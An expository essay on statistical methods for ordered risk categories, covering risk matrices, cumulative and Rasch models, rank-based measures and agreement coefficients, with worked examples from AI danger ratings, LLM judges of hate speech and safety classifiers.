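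The most direct fix is to define each category by a range of probability or loss, so that analysts can calculate the smallest and largest expected loss in every cell and see which cells overlap. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for going further and using ratio scales and probability distributions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases its warning levels on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be. It also provides a consistent way to evaluate the warnings, which earlier matrix-based warnings lacked. Weather services can make such forecasts often and compare them with what happened, but AI evaluators have far fewer events to learn from.

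When an organisation cannot give explicit ranges, it can use a lookup rule, which assigns an action to each combination of categories without arithmetic. In 2019, the American and German car industries adopted a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a table of high, medium and low priorities for action. CERT/CC chose a similar approach for software flaws. Its *Representing information* sets out the design goals, which include qualitative inputs, decisions as outputs, and no unjustified shifts to calculation. The inputs to the scheme from CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, include a flaw's technical impact, whether attackers can automate its use, and its effects on safety. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* summarizes an AI workshop whose participants also favoured if–then rules tied to measurable hazards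 when full quantification is impractical.

A lookup rule doesn't use numerical scores, but writing one still requires the judgment behind them. In a five-by-five table with up to three actions, there are 19,404 ways to assign the actions so that a higher likelihood or severity never leads to a milder response. Multiplying the usual codes and choosing two cut-offs can produce only 120 of these tables. For example, a lookup rule can require stronger action for likelihood 1 with severity 5 than for likelihood 2 with severity 3, which multiplication can't do because the products are 5 and 6. Anyone who disagrees with the rule can question the specific cell.

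## Statistical models built for ordered categories

Ordered-category models can estimate whether new AI models are more dangerous than old ones, or whether one reviewer grades more harshly than another, without assigning numbers to the categories. A lookup rule can settle what to do about one risk, but it can't make these estimates. The spacing that ordered-category models estimate between categories depends on an assumption about the distribution of an unobserved quantity, and most of the debate about these models concerns that assumption.

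### From cut points to probabilities

The most widely used model is the cumulative model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh developed in a 1980 paper. It assumes that each case has a latent value, such as the danger of a single test run, and that the case's category depends on which cut points this value exceeds. Four categories require three cut points, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, in increasing order. The latent value is the sum of a predicted part, η, based on known facts such as which AI model produced the run, and a random part that varies from run to run.

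A run falls in category *k* or lower when its latent value is no higher than τₖ, which means that the random part is no higher than τₖ − η. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the random part is at most *x*, then

P(category *k* or lower) = *F*(τₖ − η).

Subtracting the same probability for the category below leaves the probability of category *k* alone:

P(category *k*) = *F*(τₖ − η) − *F*(τₖ₋₁ − η).

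For the lowest category there is nothing to subtract, and for the highest the first term is 1.

The analyst has to choose *F*. The logit form uses the logistic curve, *F*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and the probit form uses the normal distribution. The two curves have similar shapes and usually lead to similar conclusions, but the logit form is easier to calculate by hand.

Suppose an LLM judge sorts test runs into four categories of severity, with cut points at 0, 1.5 and 3. An older AI model has η = 0 and a newer one has η = 1. For the newer model, the three values of τₖ − η are −1, 0.5 and 2, and the logistic curve turns them into cumulative probabilities of 26.89%, 62.25% and 88.08%. Adding 0% at the start and 100% at the end, then subtracting each value from the next, gives the second row of the table.

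| AI model | η | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0 | 50.0% | 31.8% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Newer | 1 | 26.9% | 35.4% | 25.8% | 11.9% |

In practice, the analyst starts from the ratings and searches for the cut points and values of η that make those ratings most probable. The calculation uses the order of the categories but not their numbers, so numbering them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 10 gives identical results. The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so software fixes them by convention, for example by setting one group's η to 0 and the spread of the random part to a standard value.

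### Proportional odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the example, the newer model's odds of a rating above category 1 are 2.72 times the older model's. The same is true of its odds of a rating above category 2, and above category 3. This follows from the logit form, in which

log odds of a rating above category *k* = η − τₖ,

so raising η by 1 multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72, at every cut point. McCullagh called this the proportional-odds model. It lets an analyst describe the difference between two AI models with a single number, which is useful when the assumption is true.

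The assumption fails for the 60 invented models whose share at High or above fell from 80% to 50% while the share at Critical rose from 0% to 20%. A single coefficient has to move both shares in the same direction. Estimating a separate coefficient at each cut point removes this constraint, but the model can then predict negative probabilities. The log odds of High or above fell by about 0.69 per half-year, and the log odds of Critical rose by 0.81 between the second and third half-years. If both trends continued for another half-year, 33% of new models would be at High or above and 36% would be at Critical, so the share at High alone would be about −3%.

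The other common remedy is to let the spread of the latent variable differ between groups, as the probit model of the film ratings did. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* describes a free package that can relax proportional odds for only some predictors and can also fit unequal spreads.

Merging two neighbouring categories in a cumulative model removes the cut point between them and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. OpenAI's merger of "low" and "medium" in 2025 would therefore not change the true value of any coefficient, although an analyst would have less information for estimating it.

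### Comparing neighbouring categories

An adjacent-category model uses a different comparison. Instead of asking whether a rating is above or below a cut point, it compares the probabilities of two neighbouring categories:

log [P(category *k* + 1) / P(category *k*)] = η − τₖ.

With the same numbers as before (cut points at 0, 1.5 and 3, and η = 1), category 2 is *e*¹ = 2.72 times as likely as category 1, category 3 is 0.61 times as likely as category 2, and category 4 is 0.14 times as likely as category 3. Since the four probabilities must add up to 100%, they are 17.9%, 48.6%, 29.5% and 4.0%. The cumulative model gave quite different probabilities, so cut points from one kind of model have no direct meaning in the other.

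In the adjacent-category model, a cut point is the level at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely, and the cut points need not be in increasing order. Suppose there are three categories with cut points at 1 and −1. A case at level 0 then has a 42% chance of the lowest category, 16% of the middle one and 42% of the highest. At any other level, one of the end categories is the most likely, so the middle category is never the most likely rating. Cut points in a cumulative model must be in increasing order, because otherwise the middle category would have a negative probability. An analyst who wants to know whether raters use the middle of a scale as a real step can therefore learn something from the adjacent-category model that a cumulative model would not show.

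### Separating the rater from the thing rated

The many-facet Rasch model extends the adjacent-category form to ratings by several raters on several questions. It takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who devised models for ability tests, and John Linacre added the raters in 1989. The model splits η into three parts:

log [P(category *k* + 1) / P(category *k*)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

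Here θ is the level of the thing rated, for example how hateful a comment is. The item difficulty δ is higher for questions that need a more extreme case before raters choose a high category. The rater severity α is higher for raters who are more reluctant to choose a high category. (When high categories mean danger, a "severe" rater is therefore one who reports less danger.)

Suppose raters answer a yes-or-no question about a response at θ = 1, and the question's difficulty and cut point are both 0. A rater with a severity of −0.5 has log odds of 1.5 and says yes 82% of the time, while a rater with a severity of 0.5 says yes 62% of the time. If an analyst averaged the answers, the response would look more or less dangerous depending on who rated it.

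The model can separate how harsh a reviewer is from how dangerous a company is only if reviewers grade some of the same companies. If every reviewer graded a different company, a bad grade could reflect either a harsh reviewer or a dangerous company, and there would be no way to tell which.

### Nine language models and ten questions about hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the many-facet model to compare language models with human raters. The comments came from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions run from mild ones, about a comment's sentiment and respectfulness, to extreme ones, about whether it dehumanises a group or calls for violence or mass killing. Nine questions have five possible answers, and the tenth, on whether the comment is hate speech overall, has three.

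Nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 5,990 comments. They also rated a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the LLMs' answers alone, and it ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The questions were spaced similarly on both scales at the mild end, but those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLMs' scale.

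To compare severities, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' levels and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the same cut points, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers to the same question about the same comment would be about three times those of GPT-5.4. In a wider set of 33 LLMs, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe, and so closer to the humans (a correlation of 0.52).

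A single severity number per LLM doesn't show how severity varies with the question and the question order. Every LLM labelled comments as hate speech more readily than its overall severity predicted, but most were more reluctant than predicted on the three extreme questions. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of people and of LLMs said that it called for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of LLMs said that it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the extreme questions more literally. Question order also changed the severity of the four least capable LLMs. For GPT-OSS 120B, putting the most extreme question first almost halved the odds of a higher answer.

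Their most useful finding for danger ratings is about the cut points. The table lists the order of the LLMs' cut points alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Question | Cut points | Agreement among LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | In order | 0.874 |
| Sentiment | In order | 0.860 |
| Humiliate | In order | 0.820 |
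| Attack or defend | In order | 0.759 |
| Insult | One step out of order | 0.842 |
| Status | One step out of order | 0.734 |
| Violence | No overall order | 0.758 |
| Dehumanise | No overall order | 0.723 |
| Genocide | No overall order | 0.547 |

The LLMs agreed about equally well on violence and on whether a comment attacks or defends a group, but the cut points worked only for the question about attacking or defending. The comparison is inexact because the agreement figures come from the 70 reference comments and the cut points from the 5,990. The difference is probably because a comment either calls for violence or doesn't. Raters who mainly choose "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" can agree very well with each other even when the three answers in between add almost no information. Human raters had a similar problem, and the collection's creators had already merged the five answers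 to each of these three questions into two.

A mean score for violence on the original scale would treat "neither agree nor disagree" as exactly halfway between the two ends. LLM judges that score severity from 1 to 10 could have the same problem with rare and extreme behaviour, where usable middle ratings matter most. This is a guess, because Sachdeva and Boudol tested only hate speech, mostly in English, and collected one set of answers per comment.

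### Models for LLM judges

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025) proposes a more general framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Analysts fit a cumulative logit model to the judges' scores, with the judge, the AI model that wrote the answer, the question and the answer's length as predictors. One analysis can then estimate which AI model did better and how the judges distort the comparison. For example, a term for each combination of judge and AI model can reveal that a judge favours answers from its own family. The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a prior distribution for each unknown number and updates it with the data.

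All of its examples use simulated data, in which a fictional researcher called Florence grades 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 10 and compares her grades with an LLM judge's. The examples show what an analyst could learn from such a model, but they are not evidence about real judges. In one of them, people and LLM judges disagree so much that their agreement coefficient is below zero. In the fitted model, most of the disagreement comes from the LLM judges' consistently lower scores, and predicted agreement rises sharply once Florence removes this shift. If the disagreement had been random, she would have needed more judges or a better rubric.

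Florence also finds that the distances between neighbouring cut points range from 0.62 to 1.82, so the widest category covers about three times as much of the latent scale as the narrowest. An average would treat the scores as equally spaced. Dubois and colleagues list several possible reasons for a wide category. Moving through it may take a large improvement in quality, or many answers may be of about that quality. Researchers can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because the model estimates a category's width from how often raters use it and from the assumed logistic curve.

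Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combined a many-facet Rasch model of direct scores with a model of pairwise choices, using real judgments from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chatbots. They estimated that GPT-4 as a judge favoured AI models from its own provider by 0.411 in log odds, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one. Correcting for bias changed the order of roughly one pair of AI models in ten. Their evidence for the individual biases is weaker than their conclusions suggest. They report no interval for the favouritism, and their interval for a bias toward the second answer includes zero. The correction also raised the estimates for the favoured provider's models, although removing favouritism alone should have lowered them.

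Correcting an LLM judge usually requires human labels, which are expensive. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) treats an LLM's probabilities for the categories as a noisy reading of the true label and corrects them with five parameters. These control how far to trust the LLM's confidence, how far to shift its ratings up or down, how far to stretch or compress them, how widely to spread probability over neighbouring categories, and how much weight to give the LLM relative to the overall frequency of each label.

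Wang, Wang and Halgamuge tested the method on Amazon reviews, where the LLM had to predict the reviewer's star rating, and on video transcripts, where it had to predict one of seven levels of sentiment. Across four LLMs and between 5 and 100 labels, the method gave the best predictions in 76 of 80 settings, by a measure that penalises giving a low probability to the right category. With the main LLM, it did as well with 20 labels as the strongest alternative did with 28 to 54. More flexible methods overtook it only with 500 to 2,000 labels. They also prove that the correction preserves stochastic dominance when its parameters are fixed, so if the LLM's probabilities for one text dominate those for another, the corrected probabilities can't reverse the order. Flexible methods often reversed it with 20 labels.

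The shifting and stretching steps still use the category numbers as distances, so the correction assumes roughly equal spacing. This is a minor fault for star ratings, because researchers can check the predictions against the reviewers' actual stars. Danger ratings rarely come with a true label to check against, and human experts' ratings have the same unknown spacing as the LLM's.

### Stretching the latent scale

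An ordered-category model replaces arbitrary codes with estimated cut points, but the scale it places them on is also assumed. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise this objection to happiness research in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019). They show that standard models such as the ordered probit can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups have exactly equal variances.

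In the example of the two AI models whose average ratings reversed the order of their latent means, model A's danger has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and model B's has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. With enough runs, an ordered probit model would recover these values, and an analyst would conclude that A is more dangerous on average. But the analyst could replace every latent value *x* with *e*ˣ and do the same to the cut points, so that 1, 2 and 3 become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. A run exceeds a cut point on the new scale exactly when it did on the old one, so every category keeps its probability, and no number of ratings could show which scale is right.

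The order of the means does change. If *x* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of *e*ˣ is

*e*^(μ + σ²/2).

This is *e*^0.5 for A and *e*^4.3 for B, the same averages of about 1.6 and 74 as when harm grew exponentially.

A far gentler stretch would also do. If the analyst uses *e*^(*ax*) instead, with *a* greater than zero, B has the higher mean whenever

*a* > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²) = 0.4/8 = 0.05.

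When *a* is 0.05, each unit of the original scale counts only about 5% more than the unit below it. The result is this fragile because the spreads are unequal. If B's standard deviation were 1.1, *a* would have to exceed 1.9, and each unit would count almost seven times as much as the one below.

An ordered model can rank two groups in the opposite order from every increasing numerical coding of the categories. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2015) gives an example in which 20% of one group are very happy, 25% are pretty happy and 55% are not too happy, while the shares in the other group are 15%, 30% and 55%. The first group has a larger share in the top category and the same share in the bottom one, so its average rating is higher under any increasing coding. But a probit model with cut points at 0 and 1 and a different spread for each group gives the first group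 a latent mean of −0.18 and the second a higher mean of −0.14. In the model, the first group's larger share of very happy people comes from a wider spread, which also implies more very unhappy people, even though both groups have the same share in the lowest category.

In an online appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. They rejected equal variances in every case they considered. Some reversals of these findings need much stronger assumptions than others. For example, American survey answers suggest that average happiness fell slightly as national income rose. This negative association disappears if each unit of the latent scale counts about half as much as the one below it, but it becomes positive and statistically significant at the 5% level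 only if each unit counts about a tenth as much as the one below.

Bond and Lang add that groups may have different cut points. Men could be happier than women, or they could call themselves happy at a lower level of happiness, and answers in three categories aren't enough to tell which. With four or more categories, researchers can test whether groups share the same cut points, and Bond and Lang rejected this every time they ran the test. Two AI developers who rate their own models could easily have different cut points too.

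### Replies to the objection

Defenders of these surveys reply that many reversals require an implausible scale, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's results support this reply for life satisfaction. The reply is weaker for models A and B because their comparison depends mainly on how harmless the runs in the lowest category are, which can't be determined from evidence about the spacing between categories.

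An analyst could also compare latent medians, whose order doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the latent scale. Model A's median is higher, at 0 versus −0.2 for model B. But both medians lie below the first cut point, so the ratings show only that each model's median run is in category 1.

Returning to averages wouldn't avoid the problem. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that linear regression and ordered probit models make closely related assumptions in most applications. When people's reported satisfaction is normally distributed, assuming that their latent satisfaction is also normal implies that they use the scale linearly. The assumption is more explicit in the ordered model, which can also adapt when the ratings are skewed.

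The most convincing reply is to use ordered-category models to estimate quantities that don't change when the scale is stretched, such as the share of runs in the top category. That share is 0.1% for Model A and 14.3% for Model B on the original scale, the exponential scale and any other. The models can estimate it for a new release, or estimate what it would be if all judges were equally severe. If the purpose requires a mean, the scale should come from outside the ratings, for example from estimates of deaths or financial losses.

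### The Rasch school's claim to interval measurement

Supporters of Rasch models make the stronger claim that their latent scale is an interval scale. The 2020 paper on the hate-speech collection includes the phrase "constructing interval variables" in its title. Because the model is additive, the log odds for two comments with levels θ₁ and θ₂ differ by θ₁ − θ₂ for every rater, every question and every pair of neighbouring categories. Supporters argue that a difference of one unit therefore means the same thing anywhere on the scale, as one degree does on a thermometer. They also connect this to conjoint measurement, which can derive an interval scale from the way two factors combine.

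Because the claim depends on this pattern, the Rasch school expects the data to fit the model and doesn't add terms to improve the fit. Sachdeva and Boudol write that a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the property being measured. Their LLM raters fit poorly, with 30 of 90 combinations of LLM and question and 82 of 126 combinations of LLM and target group departing significantly from the additive pattern. Anyone who wants to treat these LLMs' scores as interval measurements would first have to revise the questions or replace some of the raters.

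Even a perfect fit to the Rasch model might not show that a scale is interval. Joel Michell, who demands evidence that an attribute is quantitative, pointed out what he called the Rasch paradox. If raters made no errors, each would say yes whenever a comment's level exceeded a question's difficulty and no otherwise, so their answers would reveal only the order of comments and questions. All the information about distances comes from how often raters are inconsistent. Removing the errors would therefore turn a supposed interval scale into an ordinal one, even though a better instrument should not give less information.

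A multiplicative form also fits equally well. If an analyst replaces θ, δ, α and τₖ with their exponentials, the odds of the higher category become the first divided by the product of the other three. The probabilities stay the same, but equal differences on the original scale are no longer equal on the new one. A defender of Rasch measurement can answer that the same is true of length, since people could record the exponential of every length and multiply where they now add. Lengths are quantitative because rods combine in a regular way, and a good Rasch fit would be evidence of a similar regularity.

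That answer gives some support to the claim that the property has more structure than an order. But equal differences on the Rasch scale are equal changes in the log odds of a rating, and an analyst needs further evidence to treat them as anything else, such as equal amounts of harm.

### A dozen models and three categories

Sachdeva and Boudol had tens of thousands of answers, but a comparison of capability levels may have only a dozen AI models in two to four categories. Ordered-category models lose most of their advantages in that case.

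With two categories, the cumulative model is ordinary logistic regression, with one cut point and therefore no spacing to estimate. With three categories, a model that gives each group its own mean and spread has two parameters per group to fit two independent shares. It can match almost any set of ratings perfectly, so the ratings can't test it. With four categories, each group beyond the first adds only one share for testing the model.

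Empty categories are a more immediate problem. If each of 12 AI models has a 10% chance of being Critical, there is a 28% chance that none of them is. The data then show only that the upper cut point is high, and its best-fitting value is infinite. A similar problem affects the slope when a predictor separates the categories completely. For example, OpenAI's three cyber ratings were High in February and Critical in September and November 2026. With release date as the predictor, a steeper slope always fits better, and software may report an enormous coefficient or fail to finish.

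Even when no category is empty, a single rating can move the cut points a long way. The table shows the cut points that a cumulative logit model without predictors gives for three sets of 12 ratings.

| Below High | High | Critical | Lower cut point | Upper cut point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.61 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.76 |

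Moving one AI model from Critical to High widens the estimated High category by more than half, and moving one from High to Critical narrows it by 40%, so a single precautionary rating could change the estimate by that much.

Bayesian models avoid infinite estimates because the prior distribution rules out extreme values, but with so few ratings the estimates also depend heavily on the prior. Suppose nine AI models are rated below High, three High and none Critical. Dubois and colleagues use a prior that almost always puts neighbouring cut points between 0.64 and 1.39 apart, which is reasonable for the 1-to-10 scores they chose it for. If an analyst used this prior for the 12 ratings and set the lower cut point to match the 25% rated High or above, the statistical model would estimate that about 11% of such AI models are Critical, although none of the 12 was. With a prior centred tightly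 on a distance of 3, the estimate would be below 2%.

The ratings are nearly five times as probable under the larger distance, but that is too little evidence to outweigh a confident prior. An analyst with a dozen ratings should therefore report the estimates under several priors, along with the number of AI models in each category. If the estimates differ as much as these do, they depend more on the analyst's assumptions than on the ratings.

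## Analyses that use only the order of the categories

Evaluators can count the cases in each category without assigning numbers to the categories or choosing a prior. With three or four categories, the counts fit on one line, so evaluators can nearly always publish them in full. Analysts who compare many models still want something shorter, and several summaries stay the same however the categories are numbered, as long as higher categories get higher numbers. These summaries can give different answers about which of two models is more dangerous, because they weight common and rare results differently.

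### Shares, quantiles and exact intervals

The exceedance share is the easiest summary to connect to a decision, because safety policies usually apply "at this level or above". For example, of the two models with the same average severity over 1,000 transcripts, the first had ten scores of 10 and the second had 90 scores of 2. All their other scores were 1. The share of scores above 2 is 1% for the first model and 0% for the second.

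Each share is a simple proportion, so an analyst can attach an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to it. The lower end is the true share at which a result at least this high would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the share at which a result at least this low would. For 10 cases in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. With no cases at all, the lower end is 0 and the upper end *p* solves

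(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025,

which gives 0.37% for *n* = 1,000. The first model therefore almost certainly produces severe behaviour more often in these scenarios than the second.

Small samples give much wider intervals. If 2 of 12 models are rated Critical, the interval runs from 2% to 48%, and even 0 of 12 is compatible with a true share of 26%. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. The exact interval would be too narrow for a thousand transcripts from 50 scenarios, because they contain less information than a thousand from separate scenarios.

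Quantiles use the same counts, but fix a share of the ratings and report the category reached at that share. The median, the best-known quantile, is category 1 for both models above. At the 95th percentile, the first model is at category 1 and the second is at 2. At the 99.5th percentile, the first is at 10 and the second is at 2. Analysts should choose the quantile before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterward would let them make either model look better.

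### Comparing cases in pairs

The probability of superiority, which researchers have used on LLM judges' scores, can also compare two groups of cases. If *X* is the rating of a random case from one group and *Y* that of a random case from the other, this measure and the closely related Cliff's delta are

probability of superiority = P(*X* > *Y*) + ½P(*X* = *Y*)

Cliff's delta = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*).

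Cliff's delta, named after the psychologist Norman Cliff, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group wins more often.

Suppose Model A has ratings 1, 1 and 4 and Model B has ratings 2, 2 and 2. Pairing each of A's ratings with each of B's gives nine pairs. B's rating is higher in the six pairs that include one of A's 1s, and A's is higher in the other three. B's probability of superiority is 6/9, or 67%, and its Cliff's delta is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33.

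Kendall's tau-b and Somers' D extend the idea to two ordered variables, such as release date and rating. Let *C* be the number of pairs of cases that the two variables put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. If *N*₁ pairs differ on the first variable and *N*₂ on the second, then

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*₁*N*₂)

Somers' D = (*C* − *D*) / *N*₁.

In the example, the first variable is the model being rated, with A below B. *C* is 6, *D* is 3 and *N*₁ is 9. The six ratings form 15 pairs, and the two ratings differ in 11 of them, so *N*₂ is 11. Tau-b is 3/√99, or 0.30. Somers' D is 0.33, and it always equals Cliff's delta when the first variable has only two groups.

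All these measures put B ahead, although only A reached the top category. They count a win by three categories the same as a win by one, which suits questions such as which of two chatbots usually gives the more harmful answer. A developer deciding whether a model needs the safeguards for category 4 instead needs the share of results in that category, which is one in three for A and none in three for B. With only three tests each, the exact intervals for these shares are 1% to 91% for A and 0% to 71% for B, which are too wide to answer the developer's question.

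### The weights behind a pairwise win

No order-preserving recoding can change a pairwise measure, but the measure still weights the steps between categories. The probability that a case from one group outranks a case from another equals the average of codes given to the first group's cases, where each category's code is the share of the other group below it plus half the share in it. If the other group is the second of the two models with 1,000 transcripts, a score of 1 gets the code 0.455, a 2 gets 0.955 and a 10 gets 1. The step from 1 to 2 therefore counts eleven times as much as the step from 2 to 10, because 2s are common in that group and higher scores are absent. Cliff's delta is 0.08, with the second model rated higher even though it never did anything severe.

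Thomas Lumley, a statistician at the University of Auckland, considers this kind of weighting a serious fault. In *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, he writes that when a change helps some people and hurts others, a rank test gives more weight to one group than the other, and to common values than rare ones. He guesses that this weighting is right less than half the time. It is probably right even less often for dangerous behaviour, because the rare results are often the reason for running the evaluation.

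Lumley also rejects the common belief that ordinal analyses make weaker assumptions. An analyst who won't say how a few terrible results compare with many mildly bad ones has to assume either that there is no such trade-off or that it doesn't matter how one makes it. Lumley accepts rank tests when one group is bound to dominate, as in the comparison of two fly sprays for which the chemist Frank Wilcoxon proposed his test. An AI equivalent would be comparing a model with and without a filter that can only block harmful output. He also accepts leaving the trade-off to subject experts, as publishing the exceedance shares does.

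A third option is to choose the numbers openly. In *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*, Lumley assigns 96, 93, 76, 35 and 19 to five answers about a person's health, from "excellent" to "poor", and 0 to being dead. The step from "good" to "fair" is nearly 14 times as large as the step from "excellent" to "very good". A critic can dispute these numbers directly, without first having to work out the weights as they would for a rank test.

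### Ties and small samples

When two models' behaviour is mostly harmless, most pairs will be ties, and the measures treat ties differently. In the 1,000-transcript comparison, 90% of the pairs are ties. The table also includes Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), which ignores ties. Positive values mean the second model in each comparison wins more often.

| Measure | 1, 1, 4 against 2, 2, 2 | 10 scores of 10 against 90 scores of 2 |
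|---|---|---|
| Cliff's delta and Somers' D | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gamma | 0.33 | 0.80 |

A reader could read 0.08 as a negligible difference and 0.80 as a huge one, although both are calculated from the same transcripts. Reporting the shares of wins, losses and ties (8.9%, 1.0% and 90.1%) avoids this confusion.

The usual significance test for pairwise superiority is the Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It can give a significant result even when the medians are equal, although many people believe that it compares medians. Both models in this example have a median of 1, but they differ by about eight standard errors on this test.

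With few cases, the test has the opposite problem. Six different ratings can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every rating in one group is above every rating in the other, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A comparison of two models with three tests each can therefore never be significant at the 5% level. Ties make significance even harder to reach. If one developer has ten models rated High and another has seven rated High and three rated Critical, the exact *p*-value is 0.21. The second developer would need five of its ten models rated Critical, with the first still having none, for the *p*-value to fall below 0.05.

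### Superiority in a circle

Pairwise comparisons can also fail to produce a ranking. Moving Models A and B up one category on a five-category scale gives A ratings of 2, 2 and 5 and B ratings of 3, 3 and 3. If a Model C has ratings of 1, 4 and 4, then B is rated higher than A in six of the nine possible pairs of ratings, C is rated higher than B in six, and A is rated higher than C in five.

| Comparison | Pairs won by the first | Pairs won by the second | Higher rating more often |
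|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 6 | 3 | B |
| A and C | 5 | 4 | A |
| C and B | 6 | 3 | C |

B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. More ratings in the same proportions would not remove this circle. Lumley explains that, under mild mathematical conditions, any consistent ranking of all possible sets of ratings must come from a single number computed for each set on its own. The share above category 3 and the median category are both such numbers, so neither can produce a circle. The probability of superiority is defined only for a pair of groups.

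Some analysts rank all the cases together and compare each model's mean rank, but the result then depends on which other models are included. With only Models A and B, the mean ranks are 3 for A and 4 for B. If evaluators add Model C, whose ratings on six tests are 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the mean ranks become 6.3 for A and 6 for B. A's mean rank is now higher than B's, although neither model's ratings have changed.

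All three models average 3 under equally spaced codes, and circles are mainly a risk when groups are this closely matched. Circles can't occur when each group dominates the next, as the companies' sorted safety grades did. An evaluator ranking several models by pairwise wins should compare every pair and check the results for circles before publishing the ranking.

### Agreement coefficients that measure distance

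Evaluators who use LLM judges usually report how well the judges agree with people. Exact agreement depends only on the categories, but it treats a disagreement of one category the same as a disagreement of several. Most alternatives give partial credit, which requires distances between the categories.

Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between two ratings. Suppose two judges rate 100 transcripts on five levels. One confuses levels 1 and 2 in 20 transcripts, and the other confuses levels 4 and 5 in 15. Their mean absolute errors are 0.20 and 0.15, so the second judge looks better. If the step from 4 to 5 counts double, the second judge's error becomes 0.30 and the first judge looks better. The measure is defensible as a count of category boundaries crossed, but ranking judges by it assumes that every boundary matters equally.

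Weighted kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement).

The popular quadratic weights multiply each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. A disagreement between level 1 and level 5 therefore counts as much as 16 disagreements between adjacent levels. The category definitions don't justify using 16 rather than 4 or 100.

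The ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha looks safer, since recoding the categories leaves it unchanged. It takes the distance between two categories from how often raters used them and the ones between. If *n*ₖ is the number of ratings in category *k*, the squared distance between categories *a* and *b* is

(*n*ₐ + … + *n*_b − (*n*ₐ + *n*_b)/2)².

Suppose that of 100 ratings, 90 are in category 1, six in category 2, three in category 3 and one in category 4. The squared distance is 48², or 2,304, between categories 1 and 2, and 2², or 4, between categories 3 and 4, so a disagreement at the harmless end of the scale counts 576 times as much as one at the dangerous end. An evaluator could therefore report excellent agreement even if the judges can't tell serious harm from catastrophic harm.

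### SafeAtlas-VL's five levels

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses both order-based and distance-based measures. It labels 1.5 million images, user requests and AI responses on five levels: safe core, safe leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe leaning disputed and unsafe core. For requests and responses, the levels come from the combined verdicts of three existing safety classifiers, so the three middle levels record disagreement among the classifiers.

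Wang and colleagues then trained their own classifiers. The largest chose the exact level for 71.5% of 5,000 held-out examples and was within one level for 96.6%. Both figures use only the order of the levels. When the researchers need a yes-or-no verdict, they count "boundary uncertain" and everything above it as unsafe. The within-one figure ignores which boundary the classifier missed, so it counts a confusion between levels 2 and 3 as correct even though that error reverses the verdict, unlike a confusion between levels 4 and 5. The mean absolute error, 0.326, also assumes that the levels are equally spaced.

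They also had five annotators assign levels to 600 examples and used the most common answer for each example as the reference. The table shows numbers of examples, calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the level | Exact | Off by one | Off by two or more | Mean absolute error | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 315 | 188 | 97 | 0.655 | 0.734 |
| Largest classifier | 359 | 191 | 50 | 0.510 | 0.806 |

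The classifier matches people's levels more often than its own training labels do, and it makes about half as many large errors. But the mean absolute error implies that 8 to 15 of its errors were off by three or four levels, compared with 6 to 11 for the original labels, so it may make slightly more of the worst mistakes. Most evaluators would still prefer the classifier, and a full table of people's levels against the classifier's would let them check how often it makes these mistakes.

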